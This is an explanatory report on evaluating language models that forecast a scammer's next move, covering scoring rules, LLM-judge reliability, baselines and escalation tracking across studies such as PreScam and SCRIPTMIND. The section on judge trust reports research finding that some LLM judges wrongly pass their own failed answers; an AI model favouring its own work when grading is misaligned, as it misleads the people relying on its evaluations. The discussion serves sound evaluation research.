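The simplest score for a multiple-choice test is accuracy, the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. With four options, a score of 62.5% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. A model that gives the fee a 30% chance and each other option slightly less gets the same mark as a model that gives the fee 95%, though Ruth should act differently on the two forecasts.

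The Brier score and the log score take confidence into account. To calculate the Brier score, a researcher takes the difference between each possible action's forecast probability and its outcome (1 if the action happened, 0 if it didn't), squares the differences and adds them up. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the action that happened. Lower is better for both scores.

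Suppose Daniel's next request can only be for a fee, bank details or a passport. The table shows how three forecasts would score if he asks for the fee and if he asks for the passport.

| Fee / bank details / passport | Brier, if fee | Log, if fee | Brier, if passport | Log, if passport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 1.61 |
| 90% / 5% / 5% | 0.02 | 0.11 | 1.72 | 3.00 |
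| Equal thirds | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.10 |

The confident forecast gets the best scores when it is right and by far the worst when it is wrong. The log score penalizes misplaced certainty especially heavily. A forecaster that gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so a builder who uses the log score should never allow a probability of zero.

Both are what statisticians call proper scores, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the probabilities it really holds. For a simple yes-or-no question, the proof is short. If the true chance that Daniel asks for a fee is q and the forecast is p, the expected value of the squared error is:

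(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the score worse. The second part doesn't depend on the forecast. If the true chance is 40%, even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.24. A Brier score therefore means little alone and is best compared with a simple baseline's score on the same conversations.

Scoring probabilities also penalizes long lists. Daniel may take more than one of the actions on A's list over several turns, so a researcher would score each of the six actions as a separate yes-or-no question and average the squared errors. If A's list is read as certainty that all six will happen, its average is 0.67, because four of them don't. B's list, read as certainty that two will happen and the other four won't, gets 0.33. A could improve its score by giving its weaker guesses low probabilities, which would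 also show Ruth which guesses to take seriously.

Neither *PreScam* nor *SCRIPTMIND*, the Korean study of phone scams, uses the Brier or log score to evaluate forecasts of the scammer's next move. Their results can't show whether moves that a model gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time.

### How far to trust the judge

*PreScam*'s hit rates depend on GPT-4o-mini's decisions about whether a forecast covers a real action. Sun and colleagues compared those decisions with a human reviewer's for 199 real actions in 100 conversations, and the two agreed on 92.0% of them. The reviewer counted 78% of the actions as hits, so calling every action a hit would have produced 78% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.774, which is good for a task that requires interpretation.

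The judge and the reviewer both marked 145 actions as hits and 38 as misses. The judge rejected ten that the reviewer accepted and accepted six that the reviewer rejected. If the reviewer was always right, the judge recognised 93.5% of real hits (its sensitivity) and 86.4% of real misses (its specificity). Sun and colleagues report a precision of 0.935 and a recall of 0.960, but those figures assume that the judge was always right and test the reviewer against it.

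Errors like these don't cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge makes weak systems look better than they are and strong ones look worse. A weak forecaster has many misses that the judge can wrongly accept, while a strong one has many hits that it can wrongly reject. They correct for this with a formula from disease screening:

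corrected score = (raw score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the error rates above, the score from *PreScam*'s judge would on average be correct for a forecaster with a true hit rate of about 68%. Correcting for those errors would lower GPT-4o-mini's score from 40.45% to about 34% and raise the study's highest score, Claude Sonnet 4.5's in the Unlimited condition, from 79.36% to about 82%. The real differences between forecasters may therefore be somewhat larger than the published ones.

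These corrections are rough. The specificity comes from only 44 actions that the reviewer counted as misses. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, uncertainty about the judge's error rates alone adds a margin of about nine points either way to the corrected 34%. They recommend choosing examples for people to label based on where the uncertainty is greatest, which for a weak forecaster means labelling more misses.

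The validation used only one reviewer, so it doesn't measure how often two people would agree. It covered hit-or-miss decisions, so it doesn't apply to the technique labels or to precision. Agreement was lowest, at 88.4%, in conversations with a single remaining action, where one mistake changes the score from 0 to 1.

Another problem is that GPT-4o-mini, the judge, is also one of the five forecasters, so it scores its own forecasts. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied judges that give yes-or-no verdicts on separate criteria, much as *PreScam*'s does, using tasks where software could check the answers. Some of the 12 models tested, which did not include GPT-4o-mini, were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed answer if it was their own. The bias extended to models from the same family, which is relevant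 because GPT-5-chat, another *PreScam* forecaster, also comes from OpenAI. However, the size of the effect varied greatly, and on a test of instruction following it was statistically significant for only two judges.

Other research suggests this favouritism is often smaller than it looks. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often preferred the replacement too, which suggests they were simply unsure about hard questions. About half the earlier findings of self-preference were no longer statistically significant after this comparison. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges weren't told whose work they were marking, but that labelling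 a selection as the judge's own raised its score even when the label was false. *PreScam*'s prompts attribute the forecasts only to "an AI system", so they avoid this labelling bias.

GPT-4o-mini still had the lowest action hit rate in both conditions. If it favoured its own forecasts, it may have been even further behind than the results show.

A judge that marks some forecasters more accurately than others could cause larger errors. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But in the raw marks from one judge, Mistral Large, Gemma came out 12.7 points behind, because that judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened this false gap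 to 33 points.

*PreScam*'s judge was much more accurate overall than Mistral Large in that case, but Sun and colleagues don't give the judge's error rates for each forecaster. If one model writes specific predictions and another writes vague ones, the judge might accept far more of the second model's misses. The corrected scores above assume that this doesn't happen. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for every model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when they differ between models. To measure them for a test like *PreScam*, people would need to check a sample of each model's forecasts. A majority vote among several judges from different companies would also help, since Pombal and colleagues found that this reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

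*SCRIPTMIND* uses a different kind of judge, which compares a predicted utterance with the real one and scores from 0 to 1 how far they describe the same situation, whatever the wording. Kim and colleagues checked the judge by having two experts rate 200 predictions from untrained models and 200 from fine-tuned ones. Its scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.78 to 0.85, about as well as the experts' ratings correlated with each other (0.82 and 0.83). This is good evidence that the judge ranks predictions much as an expert would, but weaker evidence about the level of its scores, because adding 0.2 to every score would leave the correlation unchanged. The highest average score in the study, 0.68, could mean that about two thirds of the predictions were right, or that nearly all were partly right.

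### What a forecast has to beat

Someone who had never read Ruth's conversation could still guess many of the manipulator's moves, so a hit rate of 70% doesn't by itself show how much reading the conversation helps a model. To measure that, a researcher needs to compare the model with forecasters that use less information and make the same number of guesses.

The simplest baseline always predicts whatever is most common, such as the techniques that scammers use most often. A better version predicts the techniques that most often follow the one in the last turn. Kim and colleagues counted such transitions in 571 phone scam calls. The scammer went from giving a false identity to stating the purpose of the call 273 times, and from stating the purpose to asking about a fictional suspect 291 times. A short program could look up the most common next step and produce a stock sentence for it. If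 a language model can't predict better than this program, it has learned no more than the usual order of the script.

Another useful baseline uses only the turn number. After round four, for example, it predicts whatever scammers most often do next at that point. Sun and colleagues included such a baseline in their separate test of tracking, where it ranked conversations by risk better than all four zero-shot language models. They did not include one for predicting actions, although late rounds probably contain more requests for money than early ones.

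A generic scam script is a slightly different test because it uses only the type of scam. For job scams, the researcher would write one list of requests, such as a fee, bank details, an identity document and a change of app, and submit it as the forecast for every job scam in the data. The researcher can also give the model the opening of a different job scam and see how far its score falls. If it hardly falls, the model is forecasting job scams in general and isn't using what Daniel wrote.

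Human experts are needed to show how much a good forecaster could achieve. A model's score of 58% is a strong result if fraud investigators who read the same openings and make the same number of guesses score 60%, but a poor one if they score 95%.

*PreScam*'s test of action prediction and *SCRIPTMIND*'s main results for next-utterance prediction include none of these four baselines. Both studies compare language models only with other language models. The experts who took part in *SCRIPTMIND* made no predictions of their own.

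## How strong and weak models compare

The results in *PreScam* can show how the models compare with each other and whether newer or larger ones forecast better, but not how good the forecasters are overall, because there is no baseline or human score to compare them with.

### Five models on the same scams

Sun and colleagues tested five models zero-shot. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B date from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5-chat, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 date from 2025. Newer models had overtaken all five by December 2026. The table gives their scores in percent, with unlimited guesses (U) and with the exact number of remaining actions given (L, for Limited).

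| Model | Action hit rate, U | Action hit rate, L | Technique hit rate, U | Technique hit rate, L | Action precision, U | Action precision, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.36 | 63.93 | 53.76 | 43.22 | 70.52 | 73.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.80 | 63.57 | 60.43 | 49.67 | 53.77 | 71.21 |
| GPT-5-chat | 71.84 | 57.53 | 58.23 | 50.91 | 73.23 | 66.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.80 | 52.52 | 55.59 | 46.43 | 67.32 | 69.18 |
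| GPT-4o-mini | 65.15 | 40.45 | 57.55 | 45.63 | 71.66 | 59.63 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered the most actions in both conditions and GPT-4o-mini the fewest. In the Limited condition, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 0.4 points behind Claude, but Sun and colleagues give no margins of error, so that gap means little.

With no limit on guesses, Llama-3.3-70B had a hit rate three points higher than GPT-5-chat, a newer and generally more capable model. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because listing more guesses raises the hit rate. GPT-5-chat's guesses were right more often, and an F1 score calculated from the published averages puts it slightly ahead, at 0.73 to 0.71. DeepSeek-V3.2 probably gained from long lists too, since its precision rose from 54% to 71% when it was told how many actions to list.

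Fixing the number of guesses widens the gap between the best and worst action hit rates from about 14 points to 23. The three models from 2025 lose 12 to 15 points, while the two from 2024 lose 22 and 25, so every 2025 model scores higher than both older ones. The newer models seem better at choosing which guesses to keep.

If the judge made the same errors with every model, correcting for them would widen the 23-point gap to about 29 points. The comparison can't separate the effects of model size and age on the gap, because GPT-4o-mini is both small and old, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models.

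### Do models grasp the intent first?

Sun and colleagues conclude that models can often predict the broad manipulative intent of the next move before they can predict the exact step. A model at that stage would predict that Daniel will put Ruth under time pressure, but not the laptop fee.

The action hit rate is higher than the technique hit rate in nine of the ten pairs of scores in the table, by between 6 and 26 points. The exception is GPT-4o-mini in the Limited condition, which scored 40.45% for actions and 45.63% for techniques.

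Scores for techniques and actions aren't on comparable scales, so they don't prove that models grasp the exact action before the technique. Random guesses can score over 50% on techniques, and nobody has worked out what they would score on actions. Technique labels are also uncertain enough that even a perfect forecast might score well below 100%. A builder could measure this limit by giving the judge the scammer's real actions as if they were a forecast, then checking how many of the recorded techniques it finds.

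Sun and colleagues support their reading with tech support scams, where GPT-4o-mini had nearly the best technique hit rate in the Limited condition (44.87%) and the worst action hit rate (28.38%). But its technique hit rate there was almost the same as its average across all scams, while its action hit rate was 12 points below its average. The example also covers only one model in one of 20 categories.

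Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on actions and last on techniques in both conditions. Writing style might explain this. The forecast "He asks for $150 for a laptop" covers Daniel's action but gives the judge no sign of urgency. "He asks for $150 tonight, before the last place goes" also covers the technique. If Claude tended to write the plainer kind of forecast, it would lose points on techniques even if its knowledge of scams were no worse. Sun and colleagues don't compare the models' styles, so this is a guess.

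### Training on one kind of scam

All five models in *PreScam* were given only instructions. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim and colleagues test the effect of first training a model on the kind of scam it has to forecast.

The 571 phone calls date from 2015 to 2019. The researchers cut each call at many points and gave the model only what came before the cut. The model had to decide whether the call was a scam, predict the scammer's next utterance and explain the scammer's intent. The researchers added an equal number of examples in which a real police officer summons someone, for a total of 22,712. They used these examples to fine-tune seven open models with between 1 billion and about 11 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The training took about 30 hours on two graphics processors.

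EEVE-Korean, a model with 10.8 billion parameters, had the best result. On the judge's scale from 0 to 1, its predictions of the next utterance averaged 0.42 before training and 0.68 after. Without training, ChatGPT-4o scored 0.45, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.39 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.31.

Fine-tuning improved EEVE-Korean's prediction in one call, where a scammer posing as a prosecutor asked whether the victim had ever visited a certain bank branch, then explained that someone had opened an account there in the victim's name. The scammer next said he was calling to find out whether the victim had sold the account or had their identity stolen. The fine-tuned model predicted this almost exactly, but before training it had predicted that he would ask again about visiting the branch.

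All seven models improved, by 0.24 on average, but only two overtook ChatGPT-4o. The raw scores had little to do with model size. A model with 2.4 billion parameters reached 0.53, while one with 8 billion reached only 0.41.

This may be because Kim and colleagues told the models to return only a label when they thought a call was honest, so a model that failed to recognise a scam made no forecast. Some of the fine-tuned models missed many scams. Kim and colleagues don't explain how they scored the missing forecasts, but if each counted as zero, we can estimate how well each model did on the scams it recognised. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published error rates on the assumption that half the test examples were scams, which those rates imply.

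| Model | Parameters | Before training | After training | Scams missed after training | Estimated score on recognised scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEVE-Korean | 10.8 billion | 0.42 | 0.68 | 2% | 0.69 |
| Midm-2.0-Base | 7–11 billion | 0.22 | 0.33 | 52% | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.41 | 38% | 0.66 |
| SOLAR | 10.7 billion | 0.16 | 0.44 | 30% | 0.63 |
| Midm-2.0-Mini | 1–2 billion | 0.11 | 0.33 | 46% | 0.61 |
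| EXAONE-3.5 | 2.4 billion | 0.30 | 0.53 | 2% | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 0.04 | 0.39 | 4% | 0.41 |

The estimates follow size much more closely than the raw scores do. They are between 0.63 and 0.69 for the four larger models and 0.41 for the smallest. If the assumption is right, several of these models learned to predict the script about equally well but came to flag scams too rarely. A builder could avoid the problem by testing detection and forecasting separately. ChatGPT-4o missed almost no scams, so its score of 0.45 needs no such adjustment.

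The intent scores support Sun and colleagues' interpretation better than their own data do. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.78 on explaining the scammer's intent, close to the fine-tuned EEVE-Korean's 0.80, but was 0.23 behind on predicting the next utterance. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku had a similar pattern, scoring 0.77 and 0.73 on intent. These general models seem to have identified the caller's intent without being able to predict his next line. But the comparison is not quite fair, because what the caller had already said revealed part of his intent, whereas the next utterance was hidden.

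The 0.68 may also overstate performance on new calls. All the scammers pose as prosecutors, and Kim and colleagues found 251 transitions between intents that occurred significantly more often than chance. A model can learn a script this regular without learning much about other scams. Kim and colleagues also don't describe how they split the calls between training and testing. If excerpts from the same call ended up in both, a model could have seen the "next" utterance in a longer excerpt during training.

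### Predicting a persuader's next strategy

Yu and colleagues tested older models on a milder form of influence in *PersuasiveToM*. A language model wrote its 525 dialogues, which cover 35 areas of everyday life. In one, Bob wants Alice to join him on a tour of a botanical garden, but she would rather go shopping. He stresses how rare the flowers are, then emphasizes the garden's history, then suggests shopping afterwards. Few of these persuaders would count as manipulators, but the task is close to predicting Daniel's next move.

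After each exchange, the model predicts the persuader's next strategy from four options. Separately, it judges whether the target is now likely to agree, unlikely to agree or neutral. Yu and colleagues asked for a direct answer in one run and told the models to think step by step in another. All the models date from late 2023 or 2024. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Next strategy, direct | Next strategy, step by step | Target's desire, direct | Target's desire, step by step |
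|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Six smaller open models | 58.9–65.1 | 59.8–67.1 | 61.4–71.5 | 50.8–68.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.5 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 77.1 | 50.1 | 68.7 |
| Humans | 86.8 | – | 84.6 | – |

GPT-4o predicted the manipulator's next strategy better than every smaller model, but not as well as people did. The human score is based on the majority answers of three computer science students to questions about 50 dialogues. One person alone might well score lower.

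The strategy question is easier than it looks because its wrong options are strategies from other turns of the same dialogue. By the last turn, the persuader has already used all three. If he never repeats himself, a model could then answer correctly by picking the only option it hadn't yet seen, whereas someone forecasting Daniel's next move has no such list of options to eliminate.

On questions about the target's desire, GPT-4o scored 50.1% when it answered directly, the lowest of the eight models, but it ranked first when instructed to work step by step. The low score is therefore poor evidence that larger models are worse at following a target's changing mind. But the instruction didn't make GPT-4o reliable over a whole conversation. It answered every desire question correctly in 19% of dialogues when answering directly and in only 7% when working step by step, compared with 61% for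 the human group. These errors matter for forecasting because a manipulator often times his request by how willing the target seems.

Yu and colleagues also showed models a full message and asked what the persuader was trying to do in it. The six possible answers come from Cialdini's principles, so they closely resemble the techniques in *PreScam*. GPT-4o chose correctly 46% of the time and people 78%. Most of the models tended to choose the answer about concessions, promises or benefits, regardless of the message. Language models that have this much trouble naming the technique in a message they can read will also have trouble scoring forecasts of techniques, which is another reason to be careful with *PreScam*'s technique hit rates.

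In *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) relabelled most of the same dialogues and gave the task to newer models. The models had to choose from nine general strategies, such as giving an example or appealing to logic, instead of four specific ones. Scores fell sharply, with GPT-4o-mini right 27.1% of the time, GPT-5 22.8% and Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, 20.7%. The most common strategy, expressing a view, accounts for 29.7% of the labels, so a program that always predicted it would probably have beaten all three models.

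GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro judged the target's desire better than GPT-4o-mini did (about 72% against 66%), but this didn't help them predict the persuader's next move. The new labels have no human score, and several of the nine strategies would often make sense at the same point, so even a very good forecaster might not score highly. Still, the small model Qwen3-8B rose from 21.4% to 39.8% when the researchers combined its probabilities with the strategies used in similar dialogues. This shows there was a learnable pattern that the newer models did not find on their own.

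### What size, generation and training each buy

Larger models are usually better at predicting a manipulator's next move, but the gains are modest. GPT-4o was 7.5 points better than GPT-4o-mini at picking the next strategy. Estimates for the Korean models suggest a similar advantage for the larger ones after all had received the same training.

Weaker models did better in one test based on the party game Werewolf. The wolves pose as ordinary villagers by day and secretly choose someone to kill each night, while the Doctor tries to guess whom they will choose. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), Llama models playing the Doctor named the right target between 62% and 100% of the time, depending on the round. GPT-4.1, a stronger model, was right 65% of the time on the first day, 14% on the second and 33% on the third. Each setting ran for only ten games, and the scores depend on how predictable the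 wolves were as well as on the Doctor's skill. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a generally stronger model will be better at anticipating a deceiver.

Evidence conflicts on whether newer models forecast better. The 2025 models did better in *PreScam* when their guesses were limited, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than GPT-4o-mini at predicting a persuader's next strategy. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models on opposing sides of simulated nuclear crises predicted each other's actions every turn. Their forecasts were scored on a scale where nuclear posturing is 175 points and a strategic nuclear threat is 850. Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2's forecasts also tended to understate the opponent's aggression, which is dangerous if the forecasts are meant to warn people. The models didn't all face the same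 opponents, so these figures aren't a reliable ranking.

No published test appears to show how well the strongest models of December 2026 forecast a scammer's next action. The closest recent work measures other things. *Beyond Detection* (2026), for example, gives models a scam conversation one turn at a time but scores the protective guidance they offer, not their predictions. Current models may be much better forecasters than those described here. An easy way to start testing this would be to run one of them on *PreScam*'s Limited condition, ideally with a baseline and a human score added.

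Training on the task has produced the largest gains so far, and in a related task a trained classifier still beat a general model from 2026. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* describes a classifier trained first on scam reports and then on conversations between banks and their customers to identify which of 18 kinds of scam a customer had met. On 1,115 test conversations, its F1 score, averaged over the 18 kinds, was 71.4%, almost 26 points above that of GPT-5.4 with a few examples in its prompt. Some of that lead may come from learning how the researchers defined the categories, and recognising a scam is easier than predicting its next step.

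Training can also teach a model to use information that a general model makes little use of. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) had models predict the next position in Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at once. Fine-tuned models predicted the changes much better when they also saw the other players' orders, while prompted models showed no comparable improvement. The task tests whether a model can work out the consequences of known moves, which is a different skill from guessing secret ones.

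A small fine-tuned model is a sensible choice when the manipulators follow a known script and there are plenty of recorded conversations to train it on. Daniel's job scam may qualify, since job scams make up nearly a third of *PreScam*. A general model is a safer starting point for a kind of scam that nobody has recorded yet, because a fine-tuned model might predict moves from the scams it was trained on. For example, a model trained on scammers who pose as prosecutors might predict that Daniel will threaten Ruth with a court summons.

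## Tracking escalation, and why fluent text does not show it

A language model can write a convincing next message from Daniel without estimating how close he is to asking for money. Sun and colleagues tested this kind of estimation, called tracking, separately from predicting actions. They conclude that models can continue a scam plausibly while missing when it escalates. Their reasoning is good, but their experiment supports this conclusion less firmly than they suggest.

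### A natural message at the wrong time

Suppose two models predict Daniel's next message from his conversation with Ruth up to turn five, in which he gives her the job and says the list closes tonight. One model predicts, "To hold your place I need $150 tonight towards your work laptop. You'll get it back with your first wages." The other predicts, "It's been lovely getting to know you, Ruth. I'll put your name forward to my manager next week and let you know what she says."

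Both messages sound like Daniel, but the one about next week belongs earlier in the conversation, before he offered Ruth the job and set a deadline. A warning based on it would suggest that she has at least a week, when the demand is one message away.

The mistake is easy to make because the same message can follow many different histories. Daniel could promise on the first day or the tenth to speak to his manager, and he could ask for laptop money after three messages or thirty. A model can therefore produce either message from the topic and tone of the conversation, without working out how far the scam has advanced. Someone who judges the message by how natural it sounds is checking only its topic and tone. To test tracking, a researcher has to ask a question whose answer depends on the scam's stage, such as how likely the next message is to contain the demand.

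Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give a mathematical version of this argument for systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In one example, a variant of Connect-4, two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and any column with space is a legal move. If the columns are 1,000 rows tall, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Most positions allow the same next moves, so checking one move at a time can't show whether the program tracks the position.

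They found the same problem when they trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The next turn the models predicted was legal nearly 100% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' outputs, it included streets with physically impossible orientations, and the models' route planning broke down when a ride included detours.

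Vafa and colleagues therefore compare what a model does after pairs of histories. Two histories should allow the same continuations if they lead to the same state, and different ones if they don't, even if the difference only appears several moves later. A builder could adapt this test for Ruth. Rewording Daniel's messages without changing what happens in them should leave the forecast risk of a demand about the same, while removing the job offer and the deadline should lower it.

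A weaker test would check that every message a model generates is possible at that point in the conversation. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls a model sound if it meets this condition. But a model that continued every conversation with small talk would pass, because a scammer can make small talk at any stage.

Unlike a board game, a scam has no rule that stops Daniel from asking for money in his first message. The stages of a scam only affect how likely each move is, so a test of tracking has to examine the model's probabilities. Fluent text is poor evidence of tracking, but a model that writes fluently may still track well.

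### Measuring how close the demand is

In *PreScam*'s tracking test, a model reads a prefix and gives a score from 0 to 1 for the chance that the scammer's next move begins the termination stage. The correct answer is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. If Daniel's request for $150 begins that stage, the answer is 0 after turn three and 1 after turn five. Sun and colleagues trained some of the models on 80% of the conversations, tested all of them on the other 20%, and reported three measures.

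**AUC**, the area under the curve, measures how well a model ranks prefixes by risk. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a prefix from just before termination than to one from an earlier point in any conversation. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving all of them would leave the AUC unchanged.

**AUPR** is the area under the precision-recall curve, or the average precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of final turns that set off an alarm. Both depend on the alarm threshold. Random scores would give an AUPR about equal to the share of prefixes that come just before termination. Each conversation has one such prefix and an average of 3.87 rounds, so this baseline would be between 20% and 26%.

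**Alert time** measures how early the alarm comes. For each model, the researchers choose the threshold at which 10% of the earlier prefixes set off a false alarm. They then calculate:

alert time = turn on which termination begins − turn of the first alarm

An alarm at turn five, just before the fee in turn six, has an alert time of 1.

### Turn number beats the zero-shot models

The simplest method in the test uses only the number of rounds so far. It can't read anything that Daniel or Ruth wrote.

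| Method | AUC (%) | AUPR (%) | Alert time (turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn number only | 77.6 | 53.3 | 1.76 |
| Word counts, trained | 81.1 | 61.6 | 1.58 |
| Five other trained models | 79.5–81.6 | 56.5–61.9 | 1.57–1.73 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 83.4 | 65.6 | 1.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, zero-shot | 69.9 | 47.3 | 1.74 |
| Qwen3-235B, zero-shot | 68.7 | 45.2 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 67.4 | 44.9 | 1.80 |
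| Grok-4.1-fast, zero-shot | 63.3 | 41.9 | 2.03 |

All four zero-shot models, from 2024 and 2025, ranked prefixes better than chance but worse than the turn number did. Fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, did best. Its AUC was only 5.8 points higher than that of the turn number and 2.3 points higher than that of a method that counts words and short phrases, so even the trained models gained fairly little from reading the conversation.

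Grok-4.1-fast had the lowest AUC but the earliest alarms. Sun and colleagues suggest that some language models are more prone to warn early, but this is doubtful because setting every model's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate removes any general difference in how readily they warn. And Qwen3-235B, another zero-shot model, had the latest alarms.

A longer alert time isn't necessarily better on this test. The correct answer is 1 only on the turn just before termination, so a perfect tracker would have an alert time of 1. A longer time comes from alarms the test counts as false, although an alarm at turn three would help Ruth more than one at turn five.

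The average also seems to leave out scams in which the model never raised an alarm. Once the turn-number method's score passes the threshold, it stays above it, so the method's alert time in that conversation is always one more than its number of false alarms. When 10% of earlier prefixes set off an alarm, the method averages at most 0.39 false alarms per conversation. If missed scams counted as zero, its average alert time could not be above 1.39. The published figure of 1.76 is possible only if the average covers just the scams the method caught, and by the same arithmetic it caught no more than about half of them.

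A poor tracker can therefore appear to give earlier warnings. If it misses many scams on the turn before the demand, its average includes fewer alert times of 1, and its early false alarms count for more. This could explain Grok's average of 2.03, but Sun and colleagues don't report what share of the scams each model caught. Builders should report that share next to the alert time.

### Poor tracking or missing base rates?

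The turn number is unusually informative in *PreScam* because the conversations are short. Most have three to five rounds, so a scam that has reached round four is probably almost over. The turn number would probably be much less informative in longer scams like those that CHATTERBOX recorded.

The trained models could learn this pattern from more than 9,000 conversations, while the zero-shot models received only the history of the current conversation. A zero-shot model might predict as if a job scam takes weeks and give Ruth a low risk after round three. That estimate could be sensible for a real scam but wrong for *PreScam*'s condensed records.

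The trained models could also learn where the records place the final stage, which may be at the scam's outcome rather than at the demand for money. A zero-shot model detecting the demand would be doing a slightly different task.

The best way to separate poor tracking from missing base rates is to compare only prefixes with the same number of rounds. For example, one could test whether the model gives higher scores to conversations that are about to end, among all those that have reached round three. The turn number alone would have an AUC of exactly 50% in this test, so anything above that would have to come from the text. If the zero-shot models did about as well as BERT, missing base rates would explain most of the published gap. If they stayed near 50% while BERT did much better, they would be poor at tracking, at least as *PreScam* defines it. The test can reuse the scores that the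 models have already given.

Another control would be to give the zero-shot models the number of rounds so far and the share of training conversations that ended after each round. The prompt could also include a few solved examples that mark where the final stage begins. If the models' AUC then rose well above 77.6%, they would be using the text as well as the base rates. Sun and colleagues report none of these controls.

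*PreScam* also doesn't directly show that any one model writes well and tracks escalation badly. In the tracking test, the four zero-shot models returned only a number, so there was no prose to judge. Only two of them, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, took the action test as well, and nobody rated how natural their forecasts sounded. The text-similarity scores only compare wording with the record.

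In *Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams*, Ghafariasl, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models to read a conversation with an older adult one exchange at a time and rate the risk of a scam from 0 to 10. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, often continued the conversation instead of rating the risk, so the researchers couldn't calculate its average error. This failure to follow instructions doesn't show whether the model could have judged the risk.

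Llama-3.2-1B did best; its ratings were off by 1.56 points on average. A version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 was off by 5.58 points. Giving every conversation a 5 would have been more accurate, since that rating can never be off by more than 5 points. Phi-4-mini, the largest of the four, was off by 2.06 and sometimes rated harmless conversations 8 or 9. Unlike *PreScam*, this study paired scams with honest conversations on similar topics, so it could reveal such false alarms. But ChatGPT-4o wrote the dialogues, another language model supplied the ratings treated as correct, and the test set had only 40 dialogues.

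### What arguments that turn hostile add

Researchers who forecast whether online discussions will end in a personal attack, which they call derailment, have already dealt with some of these problems. An attack could come at any point in a discussion, so an early alarm may rest on too little evidence, but waiting for one more comment may be too late.

In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) compared 13 fine-tuned models on 19,578 discussions from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. They paired each discussion that derailed with a civil one on the same topic with a similar number of comments, so the models could not use topic or length to predict derailment. The table shows the most and least accurate models. Guessing would score 50%.

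| Model | Accuracy | Attacks caught | False alarms in civil discussions | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 comments |
| CRAFT (2019) | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 comments |

As in *PreScam*, the least accurate model, here CRAFT, gave the earliest warnings. But according to the published figures, it also raised a false alarm in more than half of the civil discussions.

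Tran and colleagues also tested how much the models used the earlier conversation. When Gemma 2 saw only the latest comment at each step, its accuracy fell by 2.3 points, to 68.7%. A model can therefore score nearly as well by reacting to rude comments as by following the whole argument. A scam tracker might do the same by reacting to words such as "tonight" and "payment". A builder can check this by giving the tracker only Daniel's latest message.

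The difference was clearer in how the models revised their forecasts. Tran and colleagues measured forecast recovery, which is the share of discussions in which a model withdrew a false alarm by the end, minus the share in which it withdrew a correct one. With the full conversation, Gemma 2 scored +1.8 points. With only the latest comment, it scored −4.7, meaning it withdrew more correct alarms than false ones.

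#### When the test gives away the timing

General models can forecast derailment well if they don't have to decide when to act. Imran, Zita and colleagues (*Toxicity Ahead*, 2025) studied discussions on the software platform GitHub. They had a model summarise how the participants were behaving, then estimate from the summary how likely the discussion was to turn toxic. Without training on the task, Qwen2.5-32B reached an F1 of 0.90 and Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.85.

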